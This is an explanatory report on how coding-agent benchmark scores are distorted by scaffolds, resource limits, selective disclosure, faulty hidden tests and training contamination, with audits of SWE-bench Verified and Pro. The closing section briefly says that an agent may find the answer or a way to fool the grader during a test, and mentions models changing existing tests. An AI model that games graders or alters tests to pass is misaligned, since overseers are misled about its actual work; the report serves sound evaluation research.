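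An agent that does more work is not always more likely to succeed. For the three open-weight models in the scaffold experiment, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one. This is probably partly because agents work longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. A higher limit helps only if the agent was making progress when it reached the old one.

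### Memory and processing power

Coding agents install software and run programs during a test, so the computer they work on also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company discovered this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, when its results did not match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system immediately shut down any container that exceeded this amount, whereas the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

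Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Between the strictest and loosest settings, the share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

The extra resources had two effects. Up to about three times the recommended amount, they mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so agents were solving tasks they could not solve before.

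Raising a resource limit shifts the advantage from models that work efficiently to models that make good use of large tools. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a strict limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models need far less memory because they write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools.

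The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where most tasks need less computing power. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it has not measured this. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are known to match.

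Benchmark maintainers have started to correct for these problems. According to the data company Snorkel AI, maintainers revising Terminal-Bench 2.0 found eight tasks whose limits were so tight that even the reference solutions could not finish reliably. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources, then choosing limits that do not affect the results.

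### Cost per solved task

A percentage score doesn't show how much it cost to run the agent. A useful measure is the cost per solved task, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an agent costs $1 per attempt and solves 80 of 100 tasks with one attempt each, each solved task costs $1.25. If the agent instead makes eight attempts at every task, and a selector that chooses among them raises the number solved to 85, the total cost rises from $100 to at least $800. The five additional solved tasks therefore cost at least $140 each.

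Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi, where its score was only 1.5 points lower. Vats and Golev found a much larger difference. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in the scaffold Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.1 million in OpenCode. The number of turns was similar, so OpenCode must have used far more tokens in each turn, or counted them differently.

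Cost differences between scaffolds may well reflect how each one counts tokens. At each turn, an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model, and providers charge much less for the parts stored from earlier turns. Some scaffolds include these stored tokens in their totals, while others list them separately. The first version of Arjmandi's study, published in August 2026, treated all scaffolds alike and overstated the cost of many runs in the neutral scaffold by a factor of five to eight. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. The corrected Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records.

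Reporting cost would also make it easier to judge improvements to a scaffold. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a method that checks only the roughly 3% of steps where a second opinion seems most useful. The method raised the score of the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%. Making eight full attempts at each task might raise the score further, but would cost roughly eight times as much.

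## What developers disclose at launch

Readers can account for test settings only if the developer states them. Developers usually split that information between the launch post's table, the footnotes below it and the system card, which can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has 264 pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a 40-page chapter on capabilities, with a heading for each coding benchmark, while OpenAI organises its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) by type of risk, such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put its coding comparison for GPT-6 Astra in the launch post, where a few footnotes explain the method.

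The table below compares what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about their models' coding scores in mid-2026. The details for Claude Fable 5 come from two summaries of Anthropic's system card, one by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) and one by the website Agentpedia. The details for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's launch post.

| | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
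| Effort level | Maximum, unless noted | Whichever level scored highest |
| Attempts per task | Average of five, unless noted | Not stated |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Not named, but a footnote quotes a prompt added for FrontierCode |
| Rivals' scores | Copied from the rivals' own system cards | No source given for most coding tests |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder for outsiders to check. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first offered it to selected cybersecurity defenders on October 28, and that it was still in limited release on November 9. A competitor without access has to rely on published scores, and several rows in Anthropic's November table have no score for Carbon.

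### Missing tasks and extra attempts in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5%. Anthropic used all 500 tasks and OpenAI only 477, so GPT-5's slightly higher score does not establish that it was ahead. OpenAI said it had validated those 477 tasks on its internal infrastructure. When it launched GPT-4.1 that April, it had said that the other 23 could not run there.

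The omission leaves GPT-5's score on the full benchmark uncertain, but only within limits:

- Tasks solved: 0.749 × 477 ≈ 357
- Score if GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks: 357 / 500 = 71.4%
- Score if it had solved all 23: 380 / 500 = 76.0%

Opus 4.1's 74.5% falls inside this range, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which model would have solved more of the 500 tasks. The lower limit is pessimistic, since OpenAI's stated reason for omitting tasks was unrelated to whether GPT-5 could solve them. OpenAI had nevertheless published the equivalent figure for GPT-4.1, whose score fell from 54.6% to 52.1% when the missing tasks were counted as failures.

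Anthropic had also left out tasks when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It reported 63.7% on the 489 tasks that worked on its systems, and 70.3% on the same tasks when the model made several attempts and a selector chose among them. Starting with Claude 4 in May, it used all 500 tasks and continued to publish separate scores with and without the extra attempts.

Scores achieved with extra attempts are not comparable to scores achieved without them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in May, or 80.2% with extra attempts. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 77.2% in September, or 82.0% with extra attempts. A reader who compared Sonnet 4's 80.2% with Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's coding models had become worse.

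In the GPT-5 launch video, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores with correct numbers but bars drawn out of proportion. The bar for its older model o3, at 69.1%, was as short as the bar for GPT-4o, at 30.8%, and shorter than the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, at 52.8%. The bars therefore greatly exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup" and said that the charts in the written post were correct.

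### The best effort level

Below GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI states that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Two scores in the same column may therefore come from different effort levels, and a customer cannot tell which level either score requires.

Reporting the best of several results also inflates a score slightly, because the best result was likely a lucky one. If a model is equally good at five effort levels, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the five will on average be about 1.2 points above the model's true score. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra led the next model on the DeepSWE benchmark by 0.3 points.

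A higher effort setting can also lower a model's score. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at "xhigh" effort, at an average cost of $14.19 per task. At "max", the highest level, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task. Anthropic used the higher score in its launch table, which listed GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Fable 5.2 would have come first with either score, but Franzen notes that Carbon ran at medium effort, and the table doesn't show how it would have scored at a higher setting.

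Cost figures by effort level help buyers because the price per token can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at max effort it averaged $12.82 per FrontierCode task, while Fable 5.2 at high effort achieved nearly the same score for $6.72.

### When another model does part of the work

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos is for approved organisations, and Claude Fable, for everyone else, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a safety filter stopped Fable 5 during a test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over, which happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World (2026), citing the system card, reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that benchmark and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, where Agentpedia lists 80.0% for Fable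 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5. Some news reports gave Fable the Mythos score.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, asked Anthropic to publish scores for both versions on every test, along with how often the safeguards had intervened. Anthropic partly did this in September, when its launch table for the 5.1 models listed both versions. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that a footnote attributed a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench to the cybersecurity safeguards. That gap is larger than the 2.1 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table.

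Evaluators can count the substitute model's answers, treat each intervention as a failure, or leave out the affected tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in outside tests that counted the substitute's answers, but fell significantly in tests that treated refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. But the effect was small on the main index of the testing company Vals AI, where counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 75.14% to between 74% and 75%.

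Leaving tasks out creates the same problem as the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model was used. If those tasks were harder than average, excluding them raised Fable's score.

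Counting the substitute's answers seems best for a score meant to guide customers, since they receive those answers too. The Mythos score is more useful to researchers who want to know what the underlying model can do.

### Where rivals' scores come from

Testing every competitor is expensive, so developers often copy scores from elsewhere. Anthropic states in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 that rivals' figures generally come from their developers or from public leaderboards, and that it ran some of the tests itself. Copying scores also avoids the suspicion that Anthropic tested a competitor carelessly, but it can put results from different scaffolds side by side. In the June figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, while Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% in mini-SWE-agent, so the 0.9-point gap is no evidence that one model is better.

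Anthropic and OpenAI both included Terminal-Bench-Science in their September launch tables. The benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a scientific investigation through a command line. The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's scores, and OpenAI's scores are in its own launch post.

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
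| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's table but lower in OpenAI's. Vellum explains that Anthropic used its own set-up, while on the public leaderboard each task was run three times in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and Opus 5 scored 30.0%. OpenAI's figure for Opus 5 matches the leaderboard, and its figure for the newer Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI probably took its Claude scores from both sources, in which case they are not strictly comparable even with each other.

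The standard error for each model was between 3.5 and 4.5 points. The disagreement over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore easily be due to chance, but Fable 5.1's improvement of more than 20 points is too large for chance to explain.

OpenAI disclosed some mismatches of this kind in footnotes. For BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, it copied Claude scores that reflected three changes Anthropic had made to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, it used Claude scores from the official settings instead of Anthropic's version, which had modified tasks and grading. The footnotes at least let readers see that the two rows follow different rules.

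### Choosing the tests

A developer can give a misleading picture with accurate scores by choosing which tests to include. By Franzen's count, one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's November table. That count depends on Anthropic's choice of tests, but an outside comparison, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also favoured Fable 5.2. It ranked the model first on an index that combines several benchmarks, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

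OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but the model led on only three of the six coding results in OpenAI's own launch table. Claude Fable 5 scored higher on both parts of FrontierCode 1.1, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's coding index. GPT-6 Astra's largest lead was on OpenAI's private test of database migration, where it scored 63.9% and the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 57.8%. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 2.1 points.

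A private test may measure something that public benchmarks miss, and its tasks are less likely to be in competitors' training data. But the developer chooses the tasks, runs the competitors' models and decides whether to publish the results. It may also have used similar tasks to improve its own model. A company that builds a test around the work it cares about has probably trained its model for that work too, even if it doesn't intend to mislead.

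Customers also build tests. The company behind the code editor Cursor created CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' opinions of new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. One CursorBench task is an error report followed by the word "fix". Anthropic includes CursorBench in its system cards.

Amazon used its own coding test when it released Ergo on December 1, 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, with Ergo costing a tenth as much. If that refers to the cost of the whole test, Ergo's cost per solved task was about 13% of Opus 5.5's (0.1 × 85 / 65). Amazon's test therefore supported a claim about price rather than performance. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored higher than Ergo on two coding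 tests. Because Ergo's weights are downloadable, outsiders can run it on public benchmarks in a scaffold of their choice.

Replacing one benchmark with another also makes selective reporting hard to detect. Anthropic featured SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores in June. The September card covered SWE-bench Pro and two other versions of SWE-bench in part of a page. By November, the launch table listed FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 instead. Developers have good reasons to drop saturated or faulty tests, but a company could also drop a test because a new model did badly on it. Reporting scores on the old test for one more release, even in an appendix, would let readers tell which reason applied.

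### The developer's set-up or a common one

Developers reasonably argue that a test should show what their product can do. Few programmers use a model in a researcher's minimal scaffold instead of a product such as Codex or Claude Code. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a prompt similar to part of its standard Codex instructions, with directions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI said it had not optimised the prompt for the benchmark.

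These are close to the qualities that FrontierCode grades. The prompt is fair for judging how well Codex users will be served, but it makes the comparison with other models less clear. OpenAI does not report GPT-6 Astra's score without the prompt or state whether the other models received similar instructions. On the main part of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%, so even a small effect from the prompt could have changed the order.

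The set-up a developer tests also doesn't always match its product. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and warns that the results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Products also change after launch. According to paddo, when users complained in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had become worse, an outside tester found that the model was the same but a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

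When every model gets the same tools, limits and prompt, differences in score are more likely to come from the models. This set-up can still be unfair to a model that works better in a different scaffold, as GLM-5.3-Flash's poor results in Codex suggest. In a safety assessment, it could also make a model look less capable than it is.

A launch would be most informative if it included two scores, one using the developer's own software and one using a common setup. Readers could compare models using the common-setup score, and the gap between the two scores would show how much the developer's software adds. Reporting both would roughly double the cost of testing, but the developer could do this for only one or two main benchmarks.

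### Proposed reporting standards

Several researchers have proposed rules for reporting results. Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls for developers to report the scaffold. In *STREAM*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard under which system cards would report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to get the best performance from the model, and the statistical uncertainty. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but those items apply equally well to coding.

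Developers meet these standards only in part at launch. Anthropic states its default effort and number of attempts for Claude Fable 5, and its tables for the 5.1 models list versions with different safeguards separately. OpenAI's coding table for GPT-6 Astra has 33 scores and no error bars. Without per-task results, readers also cannot compare the models on individual tasks.

Fuller reporting is clearly practical. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the effort level, output limit and temperature used in its tests, and gives a margin of error with most scores. The page is only a table of numbers and settings, and a developer could attach a similar table to a launch post.

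Developers also correct system cards after publication. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. It also changed the effort level given for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from "max" to "high". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists these corrections at the front. Two weeks later, Anthropic added that it had run the published BenchCAD tests without a grading change that the card described, though the scores stayed the same.

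## Tests that reject correct code or accept wrong code

A fully documented score is still wrong if the hidden tests misjudge the agent's code. Tests that reject correct code make a score too low, and tests that accept wrong code make it too high:

reported score = tasks really solved − correct solutions rejected + wrong solutions accepted

An agent that correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks might fail ten of them because the tests are too strict, and pass ten others with wrong code. Its score would still be 70%, even though the tests misjudged 20 attempts. The two errors also narrow the gap between agents, because a stronger agent has more correct solutions that tests might reject and fewer wrong ones that they might accept.

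Both errors come from using tests that programmers wrote for a different purpose. A programmer who submits a pull request tests one particular change and already knows the names of its new functions. Those tests don't have to work for every other correct solution, or catch mistakes the programmer didn't make.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Before it abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. Another team checked every fault that an engineer reported.

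The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- 35.5% (49 tasks) had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
- 18.8% (26 tasks) had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for features the task description never requested.
- 5.1% (7 tasks) had other faults.

The task `pylint-4551` has a narrow test. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asks pyreverse to read type hints, the labels that programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. If the code says `a: str`, the diagram should show that `a` is a string. The test file begins by importing several functions:

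```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The original programmer created `get_annotation` as part of the repair, and the issue never mentions it. If an agent gives its function another name, Python cannot load the test file and reports an error before running any tests, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

The tests for `sympy-18199` cover more than the task description does. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, then x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 in its answer. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only the missing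 zero, so models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two bugs.

All of these tasks had passed OpenAI's strict review in 2024. The later reviewers may have had an easier job, since a narrow test is easier to notice after a reasonable solution has failed it.

### How high an honest score could go

The audit suggests a rough limit for an agent that knows only the task description and the repository. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the limit would be:

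- Faulty tasks: 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82
- Share of the benchmark: 82 / 500 = 16.4%
- Highest possible score: 100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, appeared close to the limit, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026). If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

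The 84% limit is too low as a prediction of what models can score, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection could include tasks that o3 had solved in some of the 64 runs. An agent might guess a function's name from the project's conventions, fix related bugs that nobody asked it to fix, or remember the original solution from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought were almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. A score above 84% raises the question of where the model got the missing information, but it doesn't prove memorisation.

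The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 had trouble with. Tasks that o3 solved every time cannot have impossible tests, but they may have tests that are too easy to pass, which an audit of failures would miss.

The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed". Epoch AI tries to prevent some unfair failures by telling models not to change the existing tests. Otherwise, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, which would be reasonable in ordinary work but would fail the benchmark's original tests.

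### Wrong code that passes

To find wrong code that passes the tests, researchers have to examine the successful attempts. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early study, did this by hand. Three researchers compared the gold patches with passing patches from one agent, SWE-agent using GPT-4. Of the agent's 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, they judged 14 incorrect and 11 incomplete, or 22% together. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the agent solved only 22.4% of the benchmark even when these patches were counted.

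Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three stronger agents. When they ran all of each project's test files, not just the ones the official grading uses, 7.8% of the patches failed tests that the gold patch passed. One of these patches made Django encode session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor, in a format that Django's existing decoding function could not read. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

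The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They concluded that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but could not decide about the other 51. In many cases, the issue doesn't specify what the software should do.

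One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug. With a certain setting turned off, creating the point (1, 2) caused an error about imaginary coordinates, though both coordinates are real. The gold patch corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would also accept points with imaginary coordinates. The hidden tests didn't include any such points. Extrapolating from their sample, the researchers estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this had raised the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points.

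For *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a model write new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for these tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

The study also found that the grading program, which reads the names of passed and failed tests from a text log, misread names when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. More than half of the benchmark's tasks had errors of this kind in their test lists, though most did not change a verdict. Correcting the lists exposed 79 wrong patches. With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank, and the leader's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level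 with the second-place agent's.

### When stronger tests become too strict

A larger study found many more errors. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in the following way:

1. The model writes new tests for each task, including tests for code near the gold patch that other tests don't run.
2. It writes altered versions of the gold patch that contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests.
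3. Three models vote on whether each alteration is relevant to the issue and really changes what the code does.
4. If a faulty version also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, and the second-place agent took the lead with 65.4%. All 30 agents changed rank, though small changes can reorder scores this close together.

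A Django task shows how the new tests work and why some of their results are debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program, using a method that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, in case someone has entered it as a number, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. All 25 passed the original test, which used only the password "secret", but they fail the new one, which uses a number. Crashing on a numerical password is a real defect, but the issue, at least as the study summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might well have called this test too wide.

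Because tests based on the gold patch can reject other correct solutions, the researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required details specific to the gold patch. They rewrote those tests before calculating the main results. When they instead excluded the new tests for those 53 tasks, the strengthened tests rejected 15.2% of the patches, and the average score fell by 11.2 points rather than 14.6.

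The studies give the following results for SWE-bench Verified:

| Study | Passing patches examined | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 | Reading by hand | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | New tests, then reading a sample by hand | About 11% |
| *UTBoost* | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | New tests, with differences reviewed by hand | 15.7% |
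| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | Tests designed to catch deliberate mistakes | 19.8% |

The 7.8% figure is the most reliable, because it comes from tests that the projects' own programmers wrote and that the gold patches pass. It is probably too low, since those tests miss some mistakes. The higher figures depend partly on how strictly the researchers interpreted vague issues, and results also vary greatly with the method. When *SWE-ABS* applied the *UTBoost* tests to its own 11,041 patches, those tests rejected only 105.

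### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

Another task, from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has a test that requires wrong behaviour. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, because 3 is not in the list. The test expects false, so an agent that implements the operator correctly will fail. The original programmer had made this mistake and corrected it later, but the benchmark kept the earlier test.

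A commenter on the post who had audited the whole benchmark said that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The commenter had reported the problem in the benchmark's repository and received no reply.

*SWE-ABS* also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points. It chose only from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller. But the result shows that difficult tasks can have weak tests. A long, complicated change is harder for an agent to get right, and it also has more places where tests can miss a mistake.

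In May, the data company Datacurve published an audit that measured both kinds of error. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved its task. The benchmark's tests had accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. Datacurve's website gives the figures as 8% and 25%.

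If these are the shares of wrong and correct solutions that the tests misjudged, they imply a formula for the reported score, where p is the share of tasks an agent really solves:

reported score = 0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)

An agent that solved nothing would score 8.5%, and an agent that solved everything would score 76%. The two errors cancel out when an agent solves about 26% of the tasks, so scores below that level would be too high and scores above it too low. But a month later a model scored 80.3%, above the formula's maximum of 76%. Thirty tasks are too few to give precise error rates for 731, and a newer model may be better at guessing what the tests require. The language model that judged the patches may also have made mistakes.

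Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview). In the same audit, DeepSWE's error rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and designed the tests to check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it, which plausibly explains the difference. But Datacurve also designed the comparison. *Auditing DeepSWE*, a critical review of the benchmark, describes a reference solution that fails its own test.

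### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro on July 8, 2026, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reported the next day. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review, agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

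Most of the faults were overly strict tests, requirements missing from the task description, misleading descriptions, or tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, where the task description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Some of those tasks may also have weak tests, which are hard to notice when models pass them.

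As with SWE-bench Verified, models can pass some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. The agents' review found 170 broken tasks, not counting roughly 30 whose tests were too lenient, so the model must have passed at least 26 of the 170.

OpenAI was not neutral either, since its competitor Anthropic had the 80.3% score. But OpenAI had itself recommended the benchmark it was criticising, and the earlier audits had found the same kinds of fault.

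Before any of these audits, Scale AI had removed some tests that were outdated or included by mistake, such as tests that worked only in 2025, according to a note dated February 9 in the repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company's page for the benchmark, does not mention the audits. It says that people checked the tests for relevance and for flakiness (passing or failing at random). A test can pass both checks and still reject a correct solution because of a function's name.

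The best models scored above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version that Dan and colleagues used to compare scaffolds. This suggests that bad tests caused many of the remaining failures on the original benchmark, although these models are newer than the one that scored 80.3%, and the repairs may have removed some difficult tasks along with the faulty ones.

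## Scores earned without solving the task

An agent can get credit on even a sound test without solving the task. The model may have seen the solution in training, or the agent may find the answer, or a way to fool the grader, during the test. Cutting off internet access stops the agent from looking up a fix, but it can still use a solution the model memorised in training. Writing a new task prevents memorisation, but the agent may still find the answer if it is stored on the test computer.

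### How solutions get into training data

Developers train language models on public code, including the repositories that benchmarks draw on. The bug report, the programmers' discussion and the fix for Django's username bug are all on GitHub, and later versions of Django contain the corrected pattern. A model can therefore learn the fix even if its training data doesn't include SWE-bench.

The benchmark's popularity adds to the exposure. *SWE-Future* (2026) points out that issue texts, reference solutions and records of earlier test runs can end up in the data that developers use to fine-tune models or generate practice tasks. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score may also favour the version that has memorised the most, even if nobody deliberately trained it on the benchmark.

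Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom measure how much of a benchmark it contains. StarCoder, an open coding model, is an exception. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an analysis that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder's training data. For other models, researchers have to infer exposure from the models' answers.

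### What models can recall

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questions the model over 15 turns and changes its approach depending on the answers.
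3. After each turn, a judge model notes how much task-specific information the answer adds to what the question contained, and rates the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. In strong cases, a second judge checks that GPT-5 did not give too much away.
5. People review the strong examples chosen for publication.

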